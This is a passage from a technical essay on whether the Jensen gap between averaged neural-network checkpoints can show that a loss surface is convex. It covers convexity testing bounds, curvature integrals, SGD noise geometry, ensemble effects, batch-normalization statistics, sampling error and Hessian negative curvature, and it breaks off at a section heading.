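Being close in height to a convex function also doesn't guarantee similar slopes. The function x² + 0.01·sin(100x) is never more than 0.01 from x², but its second derivative swings between −98 and 102. Near the bottom it has many local minima, and its slope often has the wrong sign. The convergence proof for SGD uses convexity first to relate the gradient to the excess loss, and then to show that the loss at the averaged weights is no higher than the mean loss. The first step fails for a rippled function like this one. The second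 still holds with a small correction, since the loss at the average of 32 points exceeds their mean loss by at most 5ε. Approximate convexity in the sense of Hyers and Ulam is therefore a decent reason to average weights, but it does not make the convergence guarantee apply.

### How many measurements a test needs

Computer scientists have studied how many values of an unknown function a randomised test must look up to tell a convex function from one that is far from convex. A function is far from convex if it would have to be changed at more than a share δ of the points to make it convex. For functions on a line of n points, Belovs and colleagues showed that log(δn)/δ values are both sufficient and necessary, up to a constant factor.

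Their test uses three points at a time, as C_avg does, but it varies the spacing from immediate neighbours to points far apart. The rippled function shows why close points are needed. For two points a distance h apart, x² has a gap of h²/4, and the ripple can lower it by at most 0.02. Every pair more than 0.29 apart therefore has a positive gap, so a test that used only such pairs could not detect the ripple.

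Belovs and colleagues proved that any convexity test that chooses all its points in advance needs on the order of (n/d)^(d/2) queries on a grid with n values along each of d axes. For 10 axes with 1,000 values each, this is about 10 billion. The bound is uninformative when n is smaller than d, as it would be for a coarse grid over a million weights. For tests that can choose each point based on earlier answers, they proved a lower bound on the order of d·log n, which for a million weights means millions of queries. In 2019, they left open whether these adaptive tests must also take a number of queries exponential in d. Adaptive choice does help on a strip three points wide and n points long, where it reduces the number of queries needed from at least about √n to about log² n.

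Similar results hold for convex sets, which are relevant because a function is convex exactly when the region above its graph is a convex set. *Sample-based high-dimensional convexity testing* (2017) shows that a test that sees only random points from a Gaussian distribution and never rejects a convex set needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. The Jensen test also never rejects a convex function when the measurements are exact. *Lower Bounds for Convexity Testing* (2024) proves that the number of points must still grow with the dimension even if the test can choose each point based on earlier answers and occasionally err in either direction. The best algorithm it lists needs a number of samples exponential in roughly the square root of the dimension.

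All these bounds are for the worst possible function, and a loss surface is probably far from the worst. If its curvature changes slowly, there is much less room for violations of convexity between the measured points, and a moderate number of gaps could be good evidence. But the gaps do not test whether the curvature changes slowly, so this has to be assumed.

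## What the gap measures: average curvature between two checkpoints

For a smooth loss, each gap is a weighted average of the curvature along the line between the two checkpoints, scaled by the squared distance between them. A positive gap therefore means that upward curvature outweighs downward curvature along that line. The surface can still curve downward along much of the line and in nearly every other direction, so a set of measured gaps cannot prove convexity.

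### The gap as an integral

Let w₁ and w₂ be the checkpoints, Δ = w₂ − w₁ their difference, and g(t) = L(w₁ + tΔ) the loss on the line between them, so that t runs from 0 to 1. The gap is ½g(0) + ½g(1) − g(½). Integration by parts on each half of the line gives

∫₀^½ t g''(t) dt = ½g'(½) − g(½) + g(0)

∫_½^1 (1 − t) g''(t) dt = −½g'(½) − g(½) + g(1).

Adding the two lines cancels the slopes and leaves twice the gap on the right. Hence

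gap = ½ ∫₀¹ min(t, 1 − t) g''(t) dt.

The weight min(t, 1 − t) is zero at both checkpoints and peaks halfway between them, so the middle half of the line gets three quarters of the total weight. Curvature near the checkpoints, where SGD actually was, contributes almost nothing to the gap. *Model soups*, a 2022 paper on averaging separately fine-tuned networks, derives the same kind of formula for a network's output scores.

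By the chain rule, g''(t) = ΔᵀH(t)Δ, where H(t) is the Hessian at point t on the line. This equals the squared distance ‖Δ‖² times the curvature along the line. In a ReLU network the line also crosses kinks, where the slope jumps. A jump at t adds ½min(t, 1 − t) times its size to the gap, although it does not appear in the Hessian. The identity does not apply to the classification error, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

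For a quadratic loss the Hessian is the same everywhere, and since the weights min(t, 1 − t) integrate to ¼, the formula shrinks to

gap = ⅛ΔᵀHΔ.

### Downward bending that the gap misses

Suppose that the loss on the line is

g(t) = 4(t − ½)² + ½sin²(2πt).

The loss g(t) = 4(t − ½)² + ½ sin²(2πt) equals 1 at both ends of the line and 0 in the middle, so the gap is 1. The sine term vanishes at all three points the test uses, so the gap would still be 1 if that term were removed, leaving a plain parabola, or made a hundred times larger. But the second derivative, g''(t) = 8 + 4π²cos(4πt), is negative on about 44% of the line and is about −31.5 at t = ¼. Gradient descent with small steps from either end would get stuck in a shallow local minimum with a loss of about 0.81.

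In many dimensions, something similar can happen without any ripples. Write λᵢ for the eigenvalues of a constant Hessian and Δᵢ for the component of Δ along each principal direction. Then

gap = ⅛ Σ λᵢΔᵢ²,

which is positive whenever the upward-bending directions outweigh the others in this one sum.

Now treat the two checkpoints as independent draws from a cloud of points with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The difference of two draws has covariance 2Σ, so the mean gap is

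tr(HΣ)/4,

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A theorem in *Trajectory Soup* leads to the same result. It splits the expected excess loss of random weights near a minimum into a term for the position of their mean and a term ½tr(H·Cov) for their spread. Averaging two independent draws leaves the mean where it was and halves the covariance, so the expected loss falls by ¼tr(HΣ). The algebra for the gap works even without the paper's assumption of a convex loss.

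Suppose the Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 10 and a million of −0.0005, and the checkpoints form a Gaussian cloud with the same variance s² in every direction. The 100 steep directions add 1,000 to the trace and the million others subtract 500, so the trace is 500 and the mean gap is 125s². A pair has a negative gap only if the squares of the 100 steep components of Δ add up to less than about half their average sum, which happens for fewer than one pair in 100,000. Someone who tested 1,275 pairs would most likely see only positive gaps, even though the surface curves downward in 99.99% of the principal directions.

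The numbers are invented, but the general shape is plausible. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) describes the Hessian of a k-class classifier as having about k eigenvalues much larger than the rest. Whether many of the small eigenvalues are negative in trained networks is an empirical question.

### Why SGD noise makes the test more lenient

The cloud in this example spreads equally in all directions. With SGD, how far the weights spread depends mainly on the noise in the mini-batch gradients.

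Consider one principal direction with positive curvature λ and gradient noise of variance c. A step of SGD turns the displacement x from the minimum into (1 − ηλ)x − ηξ, where ξ is the noise. After many steps the variance of x settles at

v = ηc/(λ(2 − ηλ)),

or about ηc/(2λ) if ηλ is small. If the noise were equally strong everywhere, the weights would spread most in the flattest directions. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, λ cancels and the weights spread equally, as in the example above. Noise that grows faster than the curvature makes the weights spread more in the steep directions.

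In directions where the loss curves downward, the spread keeps growing and never reaches a steady state, because noise accumulates and the slope amplifies it. The rate of growth depends on the amount of noise.

The strength of that noise greatly affects the test. Suppose SGD runs on the surface with 100 steep directions at a learning rate of 0.1, starting exactly on the ridge in the million downward-bending directions. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the mean gap turns negative for checkpoints more than four steps apart, and the test would expose the non-convexity almost at once. If the noise is proportional to the absolute size of the curvature, and thus 20,000 times weaker in the downward-bending directions, the mean gap turns negative only for checkpoints more than about 22,000 steps apart, or 56 epochs of 391 steps each. Checkpoints a few epochs apart would then give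 positive gaps nearly every time.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wang and Wu, 2023) gives a simple reason, for squared-error loss, to expect stronger noise in directions of higher curvature. The gradient for one example is the prediction error times the gradient of the network's output. Apart from a term for the mean gradient, the noise covariance is therefore an average of the outer products of these output gradients, weighted by squared error. When the fit is good, the Hessian is close to the unweighted average of the same outer products. A direction in which the weights strongly affect the output therefore has both high curvature and strong noise.

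If the errors were unrelated to the output gradients, the noise covariance would be about 2L times the Hessian. Wang and Wu regard this as a heuristic that does not accurately describe the whole matrix. For linear models, they prove a weaker result that is sufficient here, that the noise along a given direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction within constant factors, however many weights the model has. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) has a similar theorem for a regression model. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) proves that, for linear networks and random-feature models, an overall measure of alignment has a lower bound that does not depend on the model's size. However, the theorems on single directions measure curvature by matrices that cannot have negative eigenvalues, so they do not cover the directions in which the loss curves downward, which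 matter most for a test of convexity.

For real networks, the evidence that the SGD noise covariance and the Hessian share principal directions is experimental. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and expressed the noise covariance in the Hessian's principal directions. If the two matrices shared these directions exactly, the noise along different directions would be uncorrelated. The average correlation was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise, so the directions agree fairly well but not exactly.

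Zhang and colleagues found that within single fully connected layers, the noise variance grows as a power of the curvature, with an exponent close to 1 for squared error and as high as about 1.4 for cross-entropy. At 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. They also proved that the exponent lies between 1 and 2 if the loss of each example is locally convex. Measured exponents were also in this range long before training converged, when that assumption is less plausible. *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) reports that noise variance is roughly proportional to curvature even in a randomly initialised network, but its comparison included only positive Hessian entries.

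Song and colleagues showed experimentally that noise drives SGD's movement in the steep directions. During SGD, the full gradient lies almost entirely within the few steepest directions. This concentration vanished almost at once when they switched to gradient descent on the full data, which has no noise, and it returned when they switched back to SGD. Training made no further progress when they kept only the component of each update in the steepest directions, but removing that component lowered the loss as well as ordinary SGD did. So the network learns in the flatter directions, while the steep ones mostly contribute back-and-forth motion. Because the steep directions can dominate the gap, a test based on it may be checking convexity where learning depends on it least.

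### How far the weights actually spread

The trace formula depends on the spread of the weights, and researchers disagree about the shape of that spread. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) tracked a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) during the late phase, when the loss hardly changes. They split the motion of 2,500 weights into principal components and measured the width of the loss valley along each one. The variance along a component was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of the valley's width, and therefore roughly proportional to the square of the curvature. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) also derives a larger spread in directions where the loss is less flat, for a two-layer linear network.

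Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that the principal-component method distorts such results when the record of weights is short. They used the Hessian's eigenvectors instead. After training a network of about 137,000 weights on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, they recorded the weights for 20 more epochs and measured their variance along the eigenvectors with the 5,000 largest eigenvalues. In both theory and measurement, the variance was about the same in all directions above a certain curvature, and below that curvature it shrank in proportion to the curvature.

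They attribute the smaller spread in flat directions to the usual way of drawing mini-batches, in which every example appears exactly once per epoch. The noise over an epoch then sums to roughly zero, so a push in one direction tends to be undone later. In steep directions the slope pulls the weights back long before the epoch ends, so the effect hardly matters. The crossover is at a curvature of 3(1 − β)/(ηM), where η is the learning rate, β is the momentum (the fraction of the previous step that carries over) and M is the number of mini-batches per epoch. For their run this is about 0.43.

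On either account, the weights spread at least as widely in steep directions as in flat ones. The example with the million downward-bending directions requires only that, and a bias towards steep directions makes it more extreme. If the variance in that example were proportional to the absolute curvature, the steep directions would outweigh the others in the trace by 40,000 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. But a record of the 5,000 largest eigenvalues gives little information about how far SGD moves in directions of negative curvature.

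The weights also drift. Feng and Tu found one direction with a persistent drift and a much larger variance than any other, and Kühn and Rosenow subtracted a steady drift before computing their variances. If the average displacement from the earlier checkpoint to the later one is a vector m, the mean gap gains a term ⅛mᵀHm. This term can be negative, so pairs far apart in training are a better test for downward curvature along the path than pairs close together.

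### Why a larger gap does not mean a more convex surface

On a quadratic surface, the gap is one eighth of the squared distance between the checkpoints times the curvature along the line joining them. With a curvature of 0.001, the gap is 0.002 at a distance of 4 and 0.2 at a distance of 40. With ten times the curvature, the gap at a distance of 4 is still only 0.02. A tilted plane is convex and has no gap, while the rippled function above has a gap of 1.

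A bowl of fixed curvature would therefore produce a gap that grows with distance, as in the plot by Athiwaratkun and colleagues. The larger gaps for the semi-supervised pairs do not show that their surface was more convex.

For SGD at a constant learning rate, curvature can drop out altogether. Each direction with positive curvature contributes λv/4 to the mean gap, and v is about ηc/(2λ). The contribution is ηc/8, whatever the value of λ. Adding up the directions of a bowl gives a mean gap of about

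η·tr(C)/8,

where C is the covariance of the gradient noise. Steeper walls would raise the loss of a displaced checkpoint, but they also keep it closer to the bottom, and the two effects cancel. If C stays the same, doubling the learning rate doubles the gap on an unchanged surface. Smaller mini-batches also enlarge it, because they make the gradients noisier.

Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, reached a matching conclusion from a quadratic model of SGD. In the simplest case, averaging two widely separated points on the path brings the weights as close to the minimum as halving the learning rate would. They tested this on ImageNet with a 34-layer network by branching off from the main run at half the learning rate. The branch's accuracy closely matched that of the two-point average.

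*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* reports a constant-rate run on CIFAR-100 that fits this account. Averaging Wide ResNet checkpoints that were about 65% accurate produced a network with 81.7% accuracy. This 16.7-point gap mostly reflects how high the constant rate kept the checkpoints on the walls of the loss basin, so it isn't evidence of unusually strong convexity. With a decaying learning rate, the same type of network reached 80.8% on the same data without averaging. Checkpoints at that level could have a 16.7-point gap only if their average were more than 97% accurate.

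The gap also grows with the number of checkpoints averaged. For k independent draws, the mean gap in a quadratic model is ½(1 − 1/k)·tr(HΣ). With about 160 checkpoints, this is almost twice the value for two, so the SWA figure is not directly comparable with the gap of about 1.2 points for semi-supervised pairs.

A practitioner also can't decide whether to use the averaged network from the size of the gap alone. Averaging beats the better of two checkpoints only if the gap exceeds half the difference between their errors. If the errors are 10% and 20%, the gap must exceed 5 points, so an averaged network with an error of 14% has a gap of +1 point but is still worse than the better checkpoint. This can happen even if the loss surface is exactly convex, because the better checkpoint may already be near the minimum.

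### Dividing by distance and measuring more points

An easy improvement is to report 8·gap/‖Δ‖², computed from the loss. This is the weighted mean curvature along the line per unit of distance, and for a quadratic loss it does not depend on the distance between checkpoints. It would show whether semi-supervised pairs cross a more curved region or are just farther apart. Dividing by ‖Δ‖² magnifies measurement error when the checkpoints are very close, so each value needs an error bar.

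Normalised values are safest to compare within one training run, because they depend on how the network's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Doing this to both checkpoints changes the distance between them but not the gap, so it changes the normalised curvature.

Dividing by distance does not reveal downward curvature that upward curvature elsewhere on the line has cancelled. For that, one has to measure the loss at more points. With five equally spaced points, a spacing of h = ¼, and each inner point compared with its two neighbours,

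(g(t − h) − 2g(t) + g(t + h))/h²

is a weighted mean of g'' over just that stretch. For the rippled function the five losses are 1, 0.75, 0, 0.75 and 1. The three local values come out at −8, 24 and −8, so two additional evaluations are enough to refute convexity. Finer spacing finds narrower ripples, but the quantity to be measured shrinks with h², and it soon disappears in the noise unless one uses the same large set of examples at every point.

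Sampling more points on the same line would not reveal the million downward-bending directions. In that case, the curvature is constant along each line and positive on nearly every line between two random draws, so all the local values would be positive too. Detecting the negative curvature requires stepping along one of those directions or computing the Hessian's eigenvalues.

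## Other reasons why averaging weights helps or hurts

The size of the gap, and sometimes its sign, also depends on the difference between the two checkpoints' predictions, the choice of training or test data, and the method of evaluating the averaged network. A convexity test has to separate these effects from the curvature of the training loss surface.

### The ensemble term

The gap splits into two parts if one inserts the loss of the ensemble, which averages the two networks' outputs instead of their weights:

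gap = (mean loss − loss of the ensemble) + (loss of the ensemble − loss of the averaged weights)

The first term depends only on the two checkpoints. For cross-entropy, Jensen's inequality ensures that the term is never negative, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's outputs. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) lists other losses with this property, including squared error, and traces the argument back to the early 1990s. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) explains that the term grows as the two networks' predictions differ more. Confusingly, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) uses the name "Jensen gap" for this first term alone.

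Classification error has no such guarantee. In a two-class problem, if one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.1, the first network is right, but their average prediction of 0.35 is wrong.

If the network's output scores are a linear function of the weights on the line between the checkpoints, and the ensemble averages those scores, then the averaged weights produce exactly the averaged scores and the second term is zero. The loss along the line is also convex, because it is a convex function of the scores. The ensemble effect then accounts for the whole gap, and the convexity explanation holds as well. For other networks, a large first term can hide a surface that bends downward.

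The two-weight network with output u·v·x and loss (uv − 1)² shows how. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 0) give outputs of 2x and 0, so each has a loss of 1. The ensemble's output is x and its loss is 0. The averaged weights, (1.5, 0.5), give an output of 0.75x and a loss of about 0.06. The first term is 1 and the second is −0.06, so the gap is clearly positive, at 0.94, even though the loss is concave over the last 15% of the line from (2, 1) to (1, 0). The line also has no barrier, so two networks can share a basin without the loss between them being convex. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) infers convexity from a shared basin for fine-tuned networks, and that inference needs more support.

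The opposite case is a trained network and a copy of it with the hidden units reordered. The two networks compute the same outputs, so the first term is zero and the whole negative gap comes from the second term.

*Model soups* gives an approximation for the second term. At the midpoint it reads

loss of the ensemble − loss of the averaged weights ≈ ⅛(g'' − V),

where g'' is the second derivative of the loss along the line. V measures how much the two checkpoints' scores differ. For each example it is the variance, across the classes, of the change in score from one checkpoint to the other, with each class weighted by the probability that the averaged network gives it. V is the mean over all examples. To the same order the first term is V/8, so the sum is g''/8, which agrees with the formula for a quadratic loss. Averaging the weights therefore beats averaging the outputs only if the curvature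 exceeds V, while a positive gap requires only that the curvature be positive.

The paper checked the approximation on 21 pairs of networks, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The approximation generally had the same sign as the true difference in loss, except at the highest learning rate, where the networks had moved far from their common starting point.

For the semi-supervised pairs of Athiwaratkun and colleagues, C_ens is the first term measured in test error. It accounts for 0.9 of the 1.2 points (each figure has a spread of 0.2), which leaves 0.3 for the second term. So an ensemble would also have achieved most of the gain that they took as evidence of convexity.

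### How closely averaged weights imitate an ensemble

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* argues that the second term should be small for checkpoints that lie close together. Write each checkpoint as the average plus a displacement, wᵢ = w_SWA + Δᵢ, so that the displacements add up to zero. If f is one of the network's outputs, then

f(wᵢ) = f(w_SWA) + ∇f(w_SWA)·Δᵢ + terms of order ‖Δᵢ‖².

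Averaging over the checkpoints cancels the first-order term, so the ensemble's output differs from that of the averaged weights only at second order, while two checkpoints differ from each other at first order. Halving all the displacements would halve the differences between checkpoints but cut the difference between the ensemble and the averaged network to a quarter.

The paper tested this on CIFAR-100 with a 164-layer network and checkpoints from 20 epochs of Fast Geometric Ensembling, a method that collects networks for an ensemble from a single training run with a cyclical learning rate. The average length of the difference between class-probability vectors was 0.126 for consecutive checkpoints and 0.079 for the averaged network and the ensemble. Consecutive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87.33% of the test images, while the averaged network and the ensemble agreed on 95.26%.

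These numbers support the direction of the argument, but 0.079 is 63% of 0.126, so the network was far from linear over these distances. The labels differed on 4.74% of the images, which allows a second term of up to 4.74 points of error in either direction, several times the gap found in the semi-supervised experiment.

Ensembling and SWA reach similar accuracy. With the same number of training epochs, ensembles of 6 to 12 networks beat SWA on CIFAR-100 by 0.07 to 0.81 points for three network architectures. On CIFAR-10, SWA was ahead by about 0.1 points for all three. The ensemble figures in the SWA paper come from its authors' earlier paper on Fast Geometric Ensembling, which used different checkpoints, so these differences do not exactly measure the second term.

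### Training loss and test error

SGD reduces training loss, but the published gaps are mostly measured in test error. The SWA paper plotted both along the line from the SWA solution to the ordinary SGD solution and found the two curves clearly shifted relative to each other, with the point of lowest training loss far from the point of lowest test error.

Such a shift can even reverse the sign of the gap. Suppose that the training loss of a single weight w is (w² − 1)² and the checkpoints are −1 and 1. Both have zero loss and their average, 0, has a loss of 1, so the training gap is −1. If the test loss has the same shape but is shifted one unit to the right, its values at −1, 0 and 1 are 9, 0 and 1, and the test gap is +5.

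Mislabelled training data make the training and test surfaces differ even more. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) trained a 34-layer network on a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% of the labels wrong, and kept a running average of the weights that favoured recent steps. The averaged network reached a test accuracy of 65.15% around epoch 100, nearly ten points above the best SGD checkpoint. By the end of training, its accuracy had fallen to about 55.5%, and SGD had fitted every wrong label. The researchers attribute the advantage to noise at high learning rates, which keeps the network from memorising wrong labels. A large gain in test accuracy from averaging can therefore reflect the fact that the network has not yet memorised the wrong labels.

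### Asymmetric valleys

*Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) gives a geometric reason why averaged weights can have a higher training loss but a lower test loss. It calls a direction from a solution asymmetric if the loss rises with a slope below p on one side and above c·p on the other, where c > 1, over some range of distances. He, Huang and Yuan found such directions with c above 2 for three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a 110-layer network, the slope was below 0.2 on one side and above 1.5 on the other at distances between 1.2 and 2.5.

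Suppose the training loss is a simplified valley with those slopes, 0.2 to the right of the minimum and 1.5 to the left, and the test loss is the same valley shifted one unit to the left or right with equal probability. At the minimum of the training loss, the expected test loss is ½(0.2 + 1.5) = 0.85. Half a unit to the right, on the flatter side, the training loss is 0.1 higher, but the expected test loss is only ½(0.3 + 0.75) = 0.525. He et al. prove a general version of this result for several asymmetric directions at once.

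Ordinary SGD spends most of its time on the flat side. A step from the steep side is 7.5 times as long as a step back from the flat side, so SGD needs several steps to return. The average of its positions is therefore also on the flat side.

This valley is asymmetric but exactly convex, so asymmetry is not evidence against convexity. But asymmetry does make the test gap a poor guide to the training gap. For checkpoints at −0.2 and 1.4, the training gap is 0.17, while the test gap is 0.34 if the valley shifts right and zero if it shifts left.

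To check that averaging leads away from the training minimum, He and colleagues started SGD with a small learning rate from SWA solutions for CIFAR-100:

| Network | Training accuracy of SWA | Training accuracy after more SGD | Test accuracy of SWA | Test accuracy after more SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 94.98% | 97.52% | 78.94% | 78.29% |
| ResNet-164 | 97.48% | 99.12% | 80.69% | 76.56% |
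| DenseNet-100 | 99.84% | 99.87% | 72.29% | 71.46% |

In all three cases the network got better on the training images and worse on the test images. Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, also found that the SWA solution was on the flat side of the basin it shares with the SGD solution. On CIFAR-100 the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 265 for SWA and 673 for SGD. On a code-summarisation task it was 16.79 with averaging and 16.65 without, so averaging does not always lower the curvature.

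The asymmetry depends strongly on the direction. He and colleagues found it in random directions whose entries were all positive, but usually not in directions with entries of both signs. They suspected batch normalization, partly because averaging only its parameters, 1.41% of the weights in the 110-layer network, helped more than averaging the same number of other weights. In *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Tang and colleagues found that the valley was nearly symmetric along ordinary random directions, but that the loss rose slowly one way and steeply the other when each entry of the direction had the same sign as the corresponding weight. An all-positive direction matches the signs of batch normalization's scale parameters, which normally start at 1 and stay positive. When Li and colleagues started these parameters from values spread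 evenly around zero, the asymmetry almost disappeared.

### Averaging as smoothing

Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?*, explain the benefit by the noise in SGD. Let v be the point that a noiseless gradient step from w would reach. Writing the algorithm in terms of v instead of w suggests that SGD approximately minimises

F(v) = E[L(v − ηε)],

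where ε is the gradient noise and E is the average over it. F is a blurred copy of the loss, and a higher learning rate η blurs it more. Narrow dips and bumps disappear from F even though they are still present in L. Under certain conditions, the averaged weights end up much closer to the minimum of F than the individual SGD steps do.

One of their examples is a parabola, ½w², with a small bump at the bottom. The bump has width δ and height δ², so the loss has a minimum on either side of it. The blurred function has a single minimum at zero, on top of the bump. With δ = 0.1 and checkpoints at −0.5 and 0.5, the mean loss is 0.125 and the loss at the average is 0.01. The gap is +0.115, even though the average is at a local maximum of the loss. A positive gap between widely spaced checkpoints can therefore reflect the convexity of the blurred surface rather than of the loss itself.

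In an experiment similar to that of He and colleagues, a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-100 for 600 epochs. Its weights were then averaged, and SGD resumed from the average for 200 more epochs, with a learning rate that fell from 0.02 to zero. The training loss fell, but the test loss rose and test accuracy dropped from 83.35% to 82.42%.

The theory does not show that real networks have convex losses. To bound how far SGD stays from the minimum of F, Nitanda and colleagues assume that the slope of F points away from that minimum everywhere, and more strongly at greater distances. They concede that neural networks are unlikely to satisfy this assumption perfectly. The resumed run could also occur with a convex training loss, such as the lopsided valley above.

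### Stale batch-normalization statistics

A negative gap can be an artefact of evaluation. During training, batch normalization uses the means and standard deviations of the current mini-batch. At test time it uses stored values, which may be wrong for the averaged weights because they were computed with different ones.

Suppose a first-layer unit's signal has a standard deviation of 1 in both checkpoints, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.5. With averaged weights, the unit produces the average of the two signals, which has a standard deviation of √0.75, or about 0.87. If the network still divides by the old standard deviation of 1, the signal reaches the next layer 13% too weak. Over many layers, these errors can ruin the output. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes this shrinkage as "variance collapse". In *REPAIR* (2022), correcting the internal statistics raised the accuracy of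 the network halfway between two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet to 53.2%.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues saw the same problem within single runs. Running averages of the weights over long stretches of training failed completely with the stored batch normalization statistics, but recovered once they recomputed the statistics. On CIFAR-100, their averaged ResNet-18 reached 77.99% accuracy without recomputation and 78.54% with it, compared with 77.63% for SGD. A wide residual network reached 81.88% without recomputation and 82.73% with it, compared with 81.07% for SGD. The recomputed versions also averaged over a longer stretch, but this probably explains little of the difference, because VGG-16, which has no batch normalization, scored about the same with the shorter stretch (73.64%) as with the longer one (73.62%).

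Recomputing the statistics for only the averaged network could bias the gap the other way if fresh statistics also improve the two checkpoints a little, so all three networks should get the same treatment. Language models mostly avoid the problem because their usual normalization layers, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, store no such statistics, as *AMUSE* (2026) points out.

### Sampling noise and mini-batches

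The standard error of a gap in test error depends on the images on which the three networks disagree. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images,

- the averaged network is right and both checkpoints are wrong on 60,
- the averaged network is right and one checkpoint is wrong on 400,
- the averaged network is wrong and one checkpoint is right on 280,
- the averaged network is wrong and both checkpoints are right on 20.

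These images contribute +1, +½, −½ and −1 respectively, and all others contribute 0. The total is 60 + 200 − 140 − 20 = 100, so the gap is 1.00 percentage point. The squares sum to 250, which gives a variance of about 0.025 per image and a standard error of √(0.025/10,000), or 0.16 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.3 points.

If each error rate is near 12%, treating the three as independent would give a standard error of about 0.40 points. This is far too large, because all three networks are tested on the same easy and hard images. *Model soups* accounts for this when comparing two networks by using McNemar's test, which counts only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly.

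Detecting a gap of −0.1 points would require reducing the standard error to about 0.05, which takes about 100,000 test images. Adding more checkpoint pairs does not solve this, because all pairs share the same test images and therefore much of the same sampling error.

Measuring the training loss on mini-batches saves time but adds noise to the gap. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, a gap computed from three different mini-batches of 128 has a standard error of 0.11. If all three networks use the same mini-batch and the gap on single examples has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is only 0.018. The mini-batch from the latest training step is a bad choice, however, because that step was aimed at lowering the loss on those examples, which makes the checkpoint's measured loss too low and the gap too small.

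The full loss can be convex even when the gap is negative on one mini-batch. For example, if two examples have losses 2w² and −w², their average loss is ½w², which is convex although −w² is not.

Many training runs add a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, and this can also distort the result. The penalty is convex and adds λ‖Δ‖²/8 to the gap, where Δ is the difference between the checkpoints. With λ = 0.0005, a common setting, and checkpoints a distance of 40 apart, it adds 0.1, regardless of the shape of the loss on the data.

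### A protocol for a clean measurement

1. Train several networks from different random starting points, and choose the pairs of checkpoints before looking at their losses. Selecting checkpoints by validation loss, as *Trajectory Soup* does for language models, favours lucky ones and makes the gap on the same data too small.
2. Evaluate several points on each line, including both ends. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) uses 11 equally spaced points.
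3. If the network has batch normalization, recompute its statistics at every point, including the ends, with the same training images. The same paper makes a full pass over the training set for this, while *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) makes do with 100 mini-batches.
4. Measure the loss on the full training set, or on one large fixed sample of it, with dropout switched off. If training used random shifts and flips, draw them once and keep them for all points. Report the weight penalty separately.
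5. Measure the test loss and test error at the same points, but do not use them as substitutes for the training loss.
6. Compute the loss of the ensemble of the two checkpoints, and report both terms of the gap.
7. Compute the gap for each example first and derive the standard error from those values. Report the variation between training runs separately, because more test images do not reduce it.

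## Negative curvature near the end of training

The Hessian's eigenvalues can reveal negative curvature that even an accurate measurement of the Jensen gap averages out. In theory, the negative eigenvalues should shrink in magnitude as a network fits its training data better, but some can remain even very close to a minimum. Measurements on image classifiers agree with this, but estimates for the largest language models are still too coarse to be conclusive.

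### The Gauss-Newton part and the remainder

For a network with one output per example, differentiating the loss twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = (1/n) Σ ℓ''(fᵢ) ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ ℓ'(fᵢ) ∇²fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the network's output on example i, ∇fᵢ and ∇²fᵢ are its first and second derivatives with respect to the weights, and ℓ' and ℓ'' are the first and second derivatives of the penalty with respect to the output. The sum on the left is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Its curvature in a direction d is the average of ℓ''(fᵢ)(∇fᵢ·d)², which is never negative because the usual penalties are convex in the output, so any negative curvature must come from the sum on the right, the remainder.

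The factor ℓ'(fᵢ) in the remainder measures how wrong the prediction is. For squared error, it is twice the prediction error. For cross-entropy, each class score has its own term, and the factor is the predicted probability minus 1 for the right class and the predicted probability for every other class. If a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.99, every factor is at most 0.01 in size. The remainder therefore shrinks as the training loss nears zero, unless the second derivatives of the outputs grow as fast as these factors shrink.

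Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound for ReLU networks trained with squared error. Between the kinks, the curvature in any direction is at least −C√L, with

C = √2 · k(k + 1) · r · s^(k−1),

where k is the number of hidden layers, r is a limit on the length of the inputs, and s is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a vector. If the weights do not grow, reducing the loss by a factor of 100 tightens the bound by a factor of 10.

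Milne also proved that the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is never negative where the loss of such a network is smooth. Between kinks, the output is linear in each weight when the others are fixed, so the remainder has a zero diagonal and adds nothing to the trace. By the trace formula, checkpoints spread equally in all directions have a mean Jensen gap proportional to this sum. To second order, their mean gap therefore cannot be negative, even in an untrained network with many negative eigenvalues.

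### Why language models are different

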